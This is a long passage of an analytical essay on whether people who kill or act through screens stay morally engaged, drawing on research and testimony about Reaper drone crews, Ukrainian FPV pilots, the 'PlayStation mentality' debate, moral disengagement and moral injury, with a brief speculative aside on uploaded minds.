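# Moral engagement when acting on the world through screens and remote interfaces

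## What it means to act through a screen and stay morally engaged

Mediated action is action on people or things through a device that carries out the agent's commands and sends back information. Bomb-disposal teams, some surgeons and drone pilots all work this way. When the action can hurt or kill, psychologists and ethicists ask whether someone who sees another person only as an image still attends to the harm. Much of the evidence comes from armed drone crews, because they kill remotely and researchers have interviewed and surveyed them for more than a decade. Some critics think the screen makes crews numb to the harm. Some researchers who have spent time with crews think it brings them closer to the people they kill, while others think the effect depends on what the device transmits and on the organisation around it. The same question applies, more speculatively, to a human mind copied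 into a computer, which could act on the world only through devices.

### One missile

In *The Distance Paradox*, an article for the journal of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), Peter Lee recalls the first killing he watched from inside a drone's control station. Lee, a former RAF chaplain who teaches ethics at the University of Portsmouth, had joined a British squadron at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2016. Its crews flew the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry 500-pound bombs. The screen showed two Islamic State fighters with a motorbike. One got off, Lee later told the broadcaster Forces News. The pilot then obtained permission to fire, and the missile killed the man still on the motorbike.

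A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator sit side by side. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator steers the camera and, after launch, keeps a laser on the target for the missile to follow. A mission intelligence coordinator checks that they are looking at the right person. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who has flown these aircraft, interviewed 111 American crew members who had killed with them. He puts the average cockpit at fourteen screens, with nearly ten ways of talking to the outside world. The video of the target is silent, but the controller who directs air strikes for the troops speaks to the crew by radio, sometimes with gunfire in the background. The channel, meaning everything that passes between a remote agent and the place acted on, is therefore lopsided, because the crew can hear their own side but can only see the enemy.

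Several people are involved in approving a strike. In the British arrangement, according to Forces News, an analyst studies the imagery and determines a target, and the controller gives clearance. According to a review of Lee's book *Reaper Force* in an RAF journal, British crews worked under a directive of zero civilian casualties and had to satisfy seven criteria before an attack. The final decision still belonged to the pilot, as captain. In an interview with Brookman-Byrne (2020), *‘There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies’*, Lee said that pilots could refuse a shot, and that crews could abort with the missile already in flight if a civilian wandered into the blast zone.

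In a presentation with the same title as the article, Lee (2019) quotes his book on the last moments before a launch. The crew confirm that they are happy, the controller clears them to fire, someone counts down from three, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. Lee noticed that he had stopped breathing, and then that everyone else on the headset had too. In the motorbike strike, the sensor operator held his breath for the missile's flight of about half a minute, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest.

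The explosion blots out the infrared picture, and dust can hide the target for a minute or more. Depending on their tasking, some crews then leave at once for another emergency, while others stay to assess the damage. Campo's interviewees had watched people collect body parts and hold funerals. The time crews spend watching before a strike also varies. They may have a few minutes when troops under fire call for help, or weeks when following a chosen target. One British pilot told Lee about learning when "Target A" ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. The pilot then stayed overhead while others brought the body to the family.

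### A pilot within range

The RAF flew the Reaper from 2007 to 2025. In Ukraine, far smaller first-person-view (FPV) drones now do much of the killing. The pilot steers through goggles or a screen showing the view from the drone's camera, and many of these drones carry a charge and explode on contact. The pilot usually works from a shelter near the front, inside the "kill zone". *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes this zone as a band about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of the line, where the vast majority of casualties occur. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* (Dowling) gives its reach as up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact.

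Russia and Ukraine hunt each other's drone pilots. Russia has a unit for this, Rubicon, which Ukraine also hunts. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports a Ukrainian general saying that his corps put no limit on the drones it used against every Rubicon position it found. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*).

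A Reaper crew in Nevada runs no such risk, and its members go home after the shift. One British coordinator helped kill two fighters and, after a 38-minute drive, was holding his baby. The FPV pilot stays near the front. He may have only seconds of close view, compared with weeks for a Reaper crew, and because the explosion destroys his camera, he can see the result only through a second drone.

The danger FPV pilots face makes it harder to tell how killing affects them. If a pilot has nightmares, shelling may explain them as well as killing does. Reaper pilots were not under fire, so large drones offer a clearer test of what killing through a screen does to people. But their crews also work under far more supervision than a pilot in a dugout, and results from one group may not apply to the other.

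### Four things that can come apart

Moral engagement has four parts: noticing that one's action may harm someone, giving that harm weight, letting it restrain the action, and responding to it afterwards. The psychologist Albert Bandura's better-known term, moral disengagement, covers the ways people switch off their own moral standards while doing harm. Moral engagement doesn't require refusing to kill. A pilot may watch a man play with his children and plant bombs, weigh the man's death against the deaths the bombs would cause, and then fire while remaining fully engaged.

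People can change one part of moral engagement without changing the others. For *'Never look at the face'*, Terajima (2026) interviewed Dmytro Havinskyi, a former infantryman who dropped explosives on Russian soldiers from Mavics until 2023. These small drones survive the attack, so the pilot can see its result. His rule was never to look at a face, because a face could stay with him for life. Havinskyi knew that a person was there, but he narrowed what he noticed to spare himself later, which partly worked. He said he would be all right the next day, though he came to realise that something was "still lingering" inside him.

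Moral weighing is hard to observe, but a British crew member whom Lee calls Jake described his own. He had authority to strike either of two men, with a weapon that could not hit both. He wondered what right he had to decide which of them would live another sixty years and have grandchildren. Eventually he could no longer kill a human target.

There is more evidence of restraint. Twenty-two of Campo's 111 interviewees described an order to strike in which something did not feel right. They slowed down, built their own picture of the scene and then argued for a different course. All 22 believed that unintended casualties would almost certainly have occurred otherwise. Nobody can check that, and people tend to remember such episodes to their own credit, but 22 is a large number in a group that size. Four interviewees had deliberately opted out of a mission because they were averse to killing.

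A young sensor operator in the same study reacted very differently after a strike than he had while firing. His crew received a sudden call to help troops who had already taken two casualties. He said the launch was "like a training run", with no time to think about it. The controller estimated ten enemy dead, and the troops got their wounded out. Once out of the cockpit, he began to shake. He hid in a dark room until his colleagues had left, started to drive home and had to pull over. His distress passed fairly soon, and he went on to strike again. A colleague might fire just as smoothly and then sleep badly for ten years, and nothing in the seconds before launch would distinguish the two operators.

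A pilot who spots a child near the target, calls off the shot and sleeps well would not appear in a clinic's records, though that restraint may have been the most important thing anyone did that day. But distress can follow restraint as well as violence. A Reaper crew member named Ross told Lee that the trouble came from strikes that did not happen, perhaps because civilians were near. He said that the adrenaline had no release and that he had left a threat in place that might kill someone else.

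Footage of a strike is not much of a guide to the pilot's moral engagement either. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) reports on a video that Russian military channels celebrated as the elimination of enemy forces, until independent monitors realised that the FPV drone's target was a young civilian. The pilot had about fifteen seconds to look. The video would look the same whether he failed to notice that his target was not a soldier, knew but gave the harm no weight, or cared but failed to hold back, perhaps because he was under orders.

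Evidence about one part of moral engagement does not settle the others. Rates of illness are mostly evidence about the response afterwards, and aborted strikes are evidence about restraint. It does not follow that drone crews who suffer must be careful, or that crews who fire readily must feel nothing.

### Distance and mediation

Writers on drones often conflate three things that vary independently. Physical distance is measured in metres. Psychological distance is how far away something feels in space, time, social relation or likelihood (construal-level theory, from social psychology, concerns its effects). Mediation is the presence of a device between the agent and the thing acted on.

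Lee's history of air power shows why people confuse the first two. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Second World War bombers flew at 25,000 feet, and by 2003 the RAF could launch a cruise missile from more than 500 kilometres away. Lee argues that psychological distance grew along with physical distance until the Reaper. Its crews sit on another continent, but at full magnification their view is not much different from McCudden's.

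Lee's own evidence shows that the pattern did not always hold, even in 1918. McCudden was a hundred yards from the men he killed, yet they did not feel near to him. He wrote of "the Hun" and of falling wreckage, not of the men inside, and he decided that another crew he had killed deserved to die because they must have been slack in training.

A sniper is far from the target but sees it well through a telescopic sight, with no data link or crew in between. This clear view need not unsettle the sniper. Campo cites interviews with Israeli snipers who worked calmly because they believed fully in their cause. A surgeon who operates with a robot may be in the same room as the patient, but moves the instruments and sees the tissue only through a machine. Hardly anyone worries that such a surgeon will forget that the patient is real, so mediation alone does not seem to produce detachment. The surgeon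 does have advantages that a drone crew lacks, since the purpose is to heal, the surgeon and patient have probably met, and the operating table is a few steps away.

Drone pilots disagree about how much the screen shields them. Havinskyi calls the video feed a filter. Serhii, another of Terajima's interviewees, says the screen protects him from the smell of corpses and the screams of the dying. Lee had the opposite experience in Nevada. As the dust cleared on his first strikes, he noticed a strong smell of burnt flesh and surgical chemicals, though nobody else in the room could smell anything. Hours later he traced it to his memory of a military hospital in Cyprus, where he had sat with the wounded in 2003.

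### Two kinds of injury, and a mind without a body

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as intrusive memories, avoidance, negative changes in thinking and mood, and heightened arousal after a traumatic event. For a diagnosis, the American diagnostic manual requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and it has a special rule for exposure through electronic media.

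Moral injury is a newer and less settled idea. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, used the term for the damage done when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues widened it to cover the lasting harm of committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. It involves guilt, shame and loss of trust. Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compromised Conscience* that PTSD research centres on threat and fear, whereas moral injury requires neither. Moral injury is therefore the more natural concern for someone who kills remotely, without being in physical danger.

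An uploaded mind, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular human brain that would think and remember as that person did. Nobody has made one. It would have no body, so it could perceive and affect the physical world only through cameras, microphones, machines and messages to other people. A Reaper pilot can leave the control station at the end of a shift and meet people in person, but an uploaded mind would always have to deal with them through an interface.

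Does an agent who reaches other people only through such a channel still notice the harm its actions may do them, give that harm weight, hold back because of it and respond to it afterwards? How much does the answer depend on the agent, the channel and the institution that runs it? Drone crews are the best first case to examine because they have killed people this way and many have talked about it.

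## The view that screens make killing feel like a game

The pessimistic answer to these questions, and the first to reach the public, is that people who kill through a screen tend to treat killing as a video game. This alleged tendency is called the "PlayStation mentality". Its best-known source is paragraph 84 of Philip Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), written for the UN Human Rights Council. Alston, an international lawyer, was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, and most of the report concerns the law on targeted killing. He wrote that because drone operators sit thousands of miles from the battlefield and work entirely through computer screens and an audio feed, "there is a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing". He cited no study of operators, and recommended only that states make sure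 training taught respect for the laws of war to operators who had never faced battle themselves.

The phrase spread quickly, sometimes without the word "risk". Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010) used it in the opening sentence and applied it to killings "ordered" far from the battlefield, which seems to include the people who give the orders as well as the crews. That September the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a British pacifist group, used it in the subtitle of a campaign briefing, *Convenient Killing* (Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood, 2010). The briefing stated as fact that operators see "mere blips on a screen" rather than human beings, and suggested that this might be reason enough to ban armed drones.

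Cole and colleagues compiled the briefing from public sources, without interviewing crews. The only person they quote on blips is a US Army chaplain, Keith Shurtleff, who was warning of what could happen if soldiers came to see the enemy that way. Their most concrete evidence is a US military inquiry into an attack on an Afghan convoy in February 2010, which killed 23 civilians. They report that the inquiry found drone operators had "downplayed" the presence of civilians because they wanted the attack to go ahead. This isn't evidence that the operators saw people as blips, because they could only play down the presence of civilians if they had some idea that civilians were there.

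### Three claims under one slogan

Alston had used the phrase before his report, in a February 2010 Guardian article written with the human rights lawyer Hina Shamsi. They described young personnel, brought up on video games, killing real people with joysticks. They asked how this generation would value the right to life, whether killing would become more attractive than capture, and whether commanders would accept more civilian deaths. These questions are about different people, but the phrase has since been used for all of them.

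This view includes at least three claims. The first is that victims do not seem real to the person who fires. The second is that a screen makes each killing easier, whether or not the victim seems real. The third is that governments use force more readily when their own soldiers run no risk.

Alston himself was more worried about governments, fearing that policy makers and commanders would stretch the legal limits on whom they could kill. In a 2013 report, reprinted as the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, his successor Christof Heyns argued that political constraints at home may loosen when a state suffers few or no casualties. Some lawyers read the slogan itself in this way. Dumas, in *Further Developing the ‘Playstation Mentality’*, took Alston to mean that cheaper strikes lead the attacking force to take fewer precautions. All this may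 be true, and it may matter more than anything that happens in a control station. But a government could go to war too lightly even if its crews attended closely to every death, so the claim about governments is not evidence about the person at the screen and can be set aside here.

The claim that screens make victims seem unreal and the claim that they make killing easy concern different parts of moral engagement. A person who sees the victim as unreal has either failed to notice the harm or given it little weight. But killing may also be easy for a person who notices the harm and feels less holding him back. Campo's Israeli snipers, for example, were calm even though their victims seemed real to them.

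Campo also treats separately the argument that violent games desensitise people to killing before they join a drone squadron. Payne (2025), in *The Militarization of Video Game Culture*, describes how the American armed forces use games for recruitment, training and public relations, and says that since at least 2018 they have paid serving personnel to compete in professional gaming. He thinks the games misrepresent war. If games do desensitise recruits, they would affect future infantrymen as well as future drone pilots, and the screen in the control station would not be the cause.

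### Distance and the resistance to killing

The claim that screens make killing easier is older than armed drones. In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued that most people strongly resist killing another person, and that this resistance falls as distance grows. On his curve, resistance is highest when the killer uses his hands or a knife, drops through bayonets, pistols and rifles, and is lowest for artillery and bomber crews. Grossman also described forms of emotional distance, including a "mechanical" one that comes from killing through a television screen or a thermal sight. He compared it to a Nintendo game, fifteen years before Alston made his PlayStation comparison.

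Much of the evidence for a general resistance to killing comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that he had found no sign in Marshall's papers that he ever collected such figures. Robert Engen, a Canadian historian, later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war. He found no mass failure to fire, and some officers had complained that their men fired too much. Grossman has defended Marshall, partly by arguing that armies changed their training because of his work and that more men then fired.

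Even if Marshall was right, his figure would show that many riflemen held back, which is little evidence about distance. To plot how resistance to killing changes with distance, Grossman needed comparable figures for knives, rifles and bombs, but he had mostly memoirs and interviews. The cases along his curve also differ in more than range. A bomber crew is farther from its victims than a man with a knife, but it also cannot see them and shares the killing among several people. Any of these differences could make killing easier.

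Grossman counted as "maximum range" any distance at which the killer needs a device, such as a remote television camera, to make out individual victims. That puts a Reaper crew at the bottom of the curve, however good its picture. He wrote that he had found nobody at that range who refused to kill and nobody whom such killing had traumatised. The four people in Campo's study who opted out of missions and Lee's interviewee Jake don't fit that pattern. These cases count against putting crews with so clear a view there, though they don't refute a general tendency.

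### The cubicle warrior

In 2010 two Dutch scholars of technology, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, turned the unreality claim into an argument about responsibility. Their "cubicle warrior" controls armed robots from a computer far from the fighting. Nobody can wound him, so he feels no fear. He kills by pressing a button, using controls like those of the games he may have grown up with. In their view these conditions teach him to dehumanise the enemy. They add a common principle of moral philosophy, that we can hold a person responsible for an act only if he does it voluntarily and knows what he is doing. A man who half believes he is playing a game does not fully know that he is killing people. It would follow that we cannot reasonably hold him responsible for the civilians he kills.

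The evidence for that conclusion's psychological premise is thin. Royakkers and van Est rely partly on two quotations from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. In one, a young drone pilot says that the work is like a video game, and cool. In the other, a man compares killing people to squashing an ant, after which he and his friends go for pizza. Royakkers and van Est present him as a cubicle warrior too, but he was Steven Green, an infantry private who did not fight through a screen. A reporter who had met Green in Iraq recalled their conversation in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. Within weeks of talking to the reporter, Green took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and the face-to-face murder of her and her family.

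Royakkers and van Est's worry about the future is better founded. Crews find the work stressful, as they acknowledge, and some people had proposed reducing that stress by making the picture more abstract. Royakkers and van Est imagine that this might lead to an operator who thinks he is destroying avatars in a game while real people die. Such a person would lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. But the proposal also counts against their account of existing crews, because there would be no need to make the picture more abstract if operators already saw only blips.

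### Bandura's mechanisms at the console

Albert Bandura offers a more detailed account of how a decent person might come to kill without self-reproach. In his theory, people normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but eight mechanisms of moral disengagement can weaken that restraint. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) applies all eight to drones. It covers the whole enterprise, from presidents to pilots, so readers have to work out which mechanisms the interface itself could serve.

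Three of these mechanisms have little to do with screens, since a soldier with a bayonet can use them too. In moral justification, people do harm for the sake of a worthy end, such as protecting their country from terrorists. In advantageous comparison, they compare the harm to something worse, so that a missile looks mild next to a bombing raid. They may also blame the victim for the harm.

Euphemism is different because an interface can build it into the work. Bandura's examples of American jargon include "baseball card" for a summary of information on a suspect, "jackpot" for a successful strike, and "signature strike" for one that kills unidentified people because their behaviour fits a profile. Once such a word is a label on a display or a line in a chat window, the operator sees it every time he looks at the person. An organisation can also remove the label. According to *Piloting Drone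 Aircraft is ‘Not Like a Video Game,’ Say Pilots* (Ligman, 2012), the RAF stopped using the word "compound" because it hid the fact that the buildings were people's houses. A label may also have little effect. The British pilot who spoke of "Target A" had watched the man play with his children.

Bandura distinguishes displacement of responsibility, in which people push it up to a superior, from diffusion, in which they spread it so widely that nobody feels it. Remote links make both easier. An analyst, a lawyer, a commander and a crew can take part in the same strike from different places, each doing a piece that looks harmless on its own. Royakkers and van Est expect this to get worse as crews move from controlling machines to monitoring them, since people who feel they have little control are more likely to go along with harmful decisions. Procedures matter as much as the technology. The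 British rule that the pilot makes the final decision, and may refuse, returns responsibility to one person.

Another mechanism is to ignore or minimise the consequences, which is easiest when they are out of sight, as they were for crews bombing from 25,000 feet. A drone's camera makes this harder. Bandura himself says that although the killing is remote, the operators see the carnage "in gruesome detail", and that close-ups of dead women and children haunted some of them. Ignoring or minimising the consequences is easier when a crew leaves at once for another task, or when an FPV drone's camera is destroyed along with its target.

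The last is dehumanisation. An infrared figure has no face or voice, so an operator could plausibly stop thinking of it as a man, but it is unclear whether operators do. Bandura admitted that secrecy had left him without information on the pilots' attitudes, so he inferred them from behaviour. Because pilots killed during their shifts and then went home to their families, he concluded that they were turning their moral control off and on. But a pilot who had weighed a strike carefully and thought it right would also go home after the shift, so the routine doesn't show that pilots had turned their moral control off.

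Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, objected on the basis of interviews with what were by then 72 people in the British Reaper community. He argued that mental trauma among operators was a sign of moral engagement. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou distrusts such talk of trauma, which he thinks makes one-sided killing seem heroic. Replying to Lee in *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) distinguished the mission from the means. He wrote that soldiers engage their morality in the cause but disengage it from the killing the cause requires, because the killing would otherwise devastate them.

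They also disagreed about one sensor operator, who had called Islamic State "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because its members executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee thought this was a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura thought the operator was treating the enemy as subhuman. The remark alone doesn't show who was right, because a person can judge that someone has done monstrous things and still see them as human. The exchange also shows a weakness in how Bandura uses the theory. If calm shows that disengagement has worked and distress shows that it has failed, no reaction from a drone crew could count against the theory. The wider research doesn't help much here. Reichert's *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* reviews work linking disengagement to support for war, but people can support a war without ever operating a drone.

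### Testimony and points

The best evidence that some crews dehumanised their targets comes from former crew members. Michael Haas, a former US Air Force sensor operator and instructor, was one of four former airmen who spoke to the Guardian in 2015. He said that crews learned to think of targets as "black blobs on a screen" and as ants to be stepped on without a thought. He said they called children "fun-size terrorists" and compared killing them to cutting the grass before it grew too long. Operators told themselves that the targets deserved it and had chosen their side. Haas also described a training incident, retold in The Decision Lab's *Drone Policy (2/3)*, in which a student insisted without evidence that the people on the screen were suspicious. Haas failed the student, and says he was punished for it by his superiors.

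Almost every mechanism on Bandura's list appears in this account. Haas had turned against the drone programme by the time he gave it, and he can't speak for every squadron. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019) also have a point when they complain that writers overgeneralise by casting operators either as traumatised heroes or as "joystick warriors". Still, Haas described habits of speech that he had heard and used himself, and his account reflects badly on him too. He also said that you had to kill part of your conscience to keep doing the job. If the screen alone had made the victims unreal, nobody would have needed to do that. Crews seem to have used the jokes and excuses because the people on the screen still seemed too human.

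Ukraine has made the resemblance to a game official policy. Under a scheme its digital ministry introduced in 2024, drone units upload video of their hits and receive points for each one that officials confirm. They spend the points on new drones and other equipment in an online marketplace called Brave1, and the ministry publishes rankings of the best units. In 2025 the ministry raised the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to twelve. Capturing one with a drone's help earned about ten times as much as killing him.

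The scheme's score, league table and shop resemble a video game much more than anything in a Reaper's control station does. The scheme is possible because the camera that guides the weapon also records proof of the strike. But rewarding pilots for killing a Russian soldier need not make him seem unreal to them, and an army short of drones has practical reasons to reward the units that use them well. The points could change how much restraint pilots show. A pilot who might have let a wounded man crawl away now has a reason, beyond the military one, to kill him, though the larger reward for a prisoner encourages capture instead. No study has yet compared what the same pilots did with and without the scheme, so its effect on them is unknown.

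### Grayson's objection

Kyle Grayson, a British-based scholar of popular culture and world politics, opposes the slogan without defending drones. In *Drones and Video Games* (2014), he argues that people who use it misunderstand games. He says that instead of numbing players, good games make them grow attached to characters, worry over moral dilemmas and feel that they are really there. Hartmann, in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*, supports this last point, citing experiments suggesting that players automatically feel present in a virtual world even though they know it isn't real. Hartmann also rejects the idea that players enjoy virtual violence mainly because they keep its unreality in mind.

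Grayson adds that killing does not require detachment. He draws on the historian Joanna Bourke, who studied how soldiers in the two world wars and Vietnam wrote about killing. She found that many insisted on an emotional relationship with the enemy and on their own responsibility, even when technology kept them far apart. They could think of the enemy as a man much like themselves and still kill him. Grayson finds the same involvement in the memoir of Matt Martin, an American Predator pilot. Martin compared one operation to *Civilization*, a strategy game in which the player directs whole armies, but added that the operation had real consequences. After another strike, he and his crew watched a dying man on the screen in silence.

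Grayson's own explanation is that drone crews kill because they trust what they see. The view from above, like the view in many strategy games, gives the impression that everything relevant is on the screen. This can be true in a game, because its designers decide what there is to see and often mark enemies for the player. But a drone's camera can't show everything relevant. If it shows a man digging by a road at night, someone must still decide whether he is a farmer or is planting a bomb. A crew that forgets this limit may kill the wrong person even while taking everyone on the screen seriously as a human being.

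Given this evidence, the unreality claim is wrong as a general description of drone work. It may hold for some crews some of the time, as Haas's testimony suggests, and for interfaces that convey much less than a Reaper's. But neither the screen nor the likeness to a game is enough to make people seem unreal, since even video game players, who are looking at nothing real, become absorbed in what they see.

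The claim that screens make killing easier could still be true. Bourke's soldiers, if anything, support it, because they show that a person can recognise a human being and kill him without much difficulty. Grayson's account also suggests why a screen might make this easier, since an operator who believes he has seen everything has less cause to hesitate. Being safe and sharing responsibility might also make it easier. But none of this shows that the same person fires more readily through a screen than he would on the spot. That requires a comparison, which laboratory experiments can attempt but battlefield anecdotes cannot provide.

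Even if screens make killing easier, they do not necessarily make it worse, because fear and anger also loosen restraint. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, 17 per cent of soldiers and marines said all civilians should be treated as insurgents, and those who were angry, anxious or mourning a comrade were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. A drone crew in Nevada has fewer such reasons to lash out. The calm that makes it easier to fire may also help the crew wait and look again before firing.

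## The view that screens bring operators closer to the people they harm

A drone crew that waits and looks again also sees more of the person it may kill. Opponents of the PlayStation slogan argue from this that a good camera cancels much of the effect of distance, so drone crews know their victims better than almost anyone who killed from the air before them.

The Stimson Task Force (2014), a panel of American experts set up by a Washington think tank, used this argument to reject the slogan. Its chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon adviser. The panel pointed out that snipers and cruise missiles also kill from a safe distance. It wrote that drone operators have a far more "up close and personal" view of the damage than pilots who speed past their targets in seconds, and that operators might be particularly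 vulnerable to post-traumatic stress.

For a panel with so much inside knowledge, this was a thin case, made in one paragraph and relying on a single New York Times article for its claim about stress. The panel rejected the slogan as a description of operators but accepted much of what critics said about governments. It doubted that the United States would have carried out nearly as many targeted strikes in places like Pakistan and Yemen without drones, and The Independent's *American drone policy could create a state of 'perpetual war'* led with the panel's warnings about policy.

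### Watching, staying and going home

American operators who followed targets have described watching them drink tea, buy cigarettes, do laundry and have sex. Hernando Ortega, a US Air Force medical officer, said some of this might remind crew members of things they had done themselves, which could make it harder to pull the trigger.

The philosopher Michael Walzer had noticed something similar among soldiers on the ground. *Just and Unjust Wars* discusses men who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy they had caught doing something ordinary, such as a First World War sniper who was reluctant to shoot a German taking a bath. Walzer argues that an enemy sets himself apart from our common humanity when he tries to kill us, but only for a time, and that everyday acts bring him back into it.

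Dave Blair and Karen House call the drone version "cognitive combat intimacy". Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues describe it in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* as an attachment to a human target that depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches. The attachment is one-sided because the target doesn't know the crew exists. Norrholm and colleagues also mention drone pilots who later flew ordinary aircraft over places they had watched remotely and felt they had been there before. That suggests the screen conveys a place well, but it is weaker evidence that the screen conveys a person.

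Drone crews differ most from bomber crews after the weapon lands. Second World War bomber crews dropped their bombs and turned for home, and Grossman thought that height let them deny emotionally what they knew they had done. Drone crews often have to stay and inspect the result. Chris Chambliss, a US Air Force drone operator, told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that part of the job was trying to identify body parts. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, described watching a man who had lost a leg bleed to death and slowly become the same colour as the ground on the infrared screen.

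Norrholm and colleagues describe a patient they call Tom, a Reaper sensor operator who had watched one man for several weeks before guiding a missile onto his farmhouse. A wounded figure then ran out of the back, carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom developed PTSD, with nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, and he avoided birthday parties and cookouts. He had sought treatment, so his case cannot show how common such reactions are. His worst memories were of what he saw after the strike, so the case is also better evidence about the effects of seeing the aftermath than about the effects of watching a target beforehand.

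Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that going home after each shift makes killing harder for drone operators to live with. A soldier abroad spends months in a separate world where killing is part of the job, surrounded by people who do the same work. But a drone operator regularly returns to a place where killing is forbidden, often without much time to talk to colleagues first. He may find it increasingly difficult to think of himself as both a good soldier and a good man.

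Bandura, by contrast, took the same commute as a sign of disengagement. Any effect the commute has on operators does not come from the screen. An air force could end the daily return to civilian life by housing its crews on a base for months, with the same aircraft and cameras.

Watching someone for a long time may also make it easier to kill him. Norrholm and colleagues report that drone crews witness the torture and killing of civilians. A crew that has watched a man commit such acts for two weeks knows him better than a bomber crew would, but may be more willing to kill him as a result. Whether watching a person leads to sympathy depends on what the crew sees him do.

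### Whether a licence to kill requires danger

Christian Enemark, who studies the ethics of war at the University of Southampton, adds a reason why killing in safety might itself feel wrong. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing is ordinarily wrong, and soldiers in war gain permission to kill partly by accepting the risk of being killed.
2. A drone operator far from the battlefield runs no such risk.
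3. The operator may therefore feel that he lacks this permission, and may experience the killing as a violation of his own moral beliefs, even if it was lawful.

The conclusion is about what an operator may feel, so the first premise could be false as moral theory and still support the conclusion, provided that soldiers believe the premise.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn is the best-known defender of the moral theory that killing in war requires mutual risk. He argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill enemies who have done nothing wrong personally because each side threatens the other. If one side can't be hurt, that justification no longer applies. But self-defence is not the only reason for using force. A police marksman who shoots a gunman to save a hostage may be safe himself, and hardly anyone would say that he should have stood in the line of fire first. Danger doesn't excuse killing either,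 since a soldier who crosses a minefield to shoot prisoners is still a murderer.

The traditional rules for conduct in war support the same conclusion. They require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the expected harm in proportion to the military aim, but they don't require soldiers to be in danger themselves. The political theorist Marcus Schulzke even argues that a remote crew's safety can justify stricter rules, because commanders can ask the crew to hold fire when a soldier on the ground might have to shoot to protect himself.

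So a soldier's licence to kill does not depend on personal danger. Kahn's point holds only as a claim about the victim. If the man on the screen threatens nobody, an important reason for killing him is missing, and it would also be missing if the pilot were overhead in a cockpit.

Enemark has better evidence that some soldiers feel uneasy about killing when they are safe themselves. Frank Percy Crozier, a former sniper in the First World War, came to regard the work as the "calculated murder of defenceless men". In 1991 some American pilots had misgivings about attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait and could not fight back. Bryant's crew waited for five men who had been carrying explosives through Afghanistan to fall asleep before striking them, and Bryant called the strike "cowardly murder".

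Enemark acknowledges, however, that Crozier and the American pilots were in some danger, and says that a drone operator has even less danger to appeal to. He also counts the hazards of serving aboard a submarine as a risk to sailors who launch ballistic missiles. But if accidents count, drone operators also take a risk when they drive to work. A simpler explanation for all three cases is that the victims' helplessness disturbed the killers. Since drone crews often see people who have no idea that they are in danger, Enemark's conclusion may be right even if he is partly wrong about the cause.

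The second premise is true of a crew in Nevada but false of an FPV pilot in Ukraine, so comparing the two could test the argument. If being in danger makes people feel permitted to kill, FPV pilots should find killing easier to live with than Reaper crews do. Havinskyi worked near the front and still made it a rule never to look at a face. His case alone can't settle the question, and a fair comparison would have to account for other differences, such as Ukrainian pilots defending their own country.

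Enemark accepts that protecting others can give operators permission to kill even when they are in no danger themselves. Some American operators reportedly love the feeling that they are protecting their own people. He therefore expects more moral injury from the planned killing of a suspect far from any battle than from a strike to save troops under fire. This is plausible, but crews also usually spend much longer watching the suspect before a planned killing. If they felt worse afterward, the cause could be the lack of an immediate threat or their familiarity with the victim.

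*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) extends the argument beyond war to drone swarms that search for casualties after a disaster. Their operators may see an injured person's bodily data up close without being able to give direct care. Longo says that empirical research supports the general point, but relies on Enemark, who set out to highlight a risk and did not measure it. The new case also needs a different explanation, because rescue operators have killed nobody and so can't be suffering from the lack of a licence to kill. If they suffer, it is more likely because they can see someone in need and do little to help.

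### A defence by a Predator pilot

Joseph Chapa logged more than 1,400 hours as a Predator pilot and instructor and holds a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to the notes for *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*, a 2026 podcast episode from Prosthetic Gods. In his book *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022), he judges remote war by the standards of the just war tradition and examines how it affects the virtues, psychology and responsibility of those who fight it.

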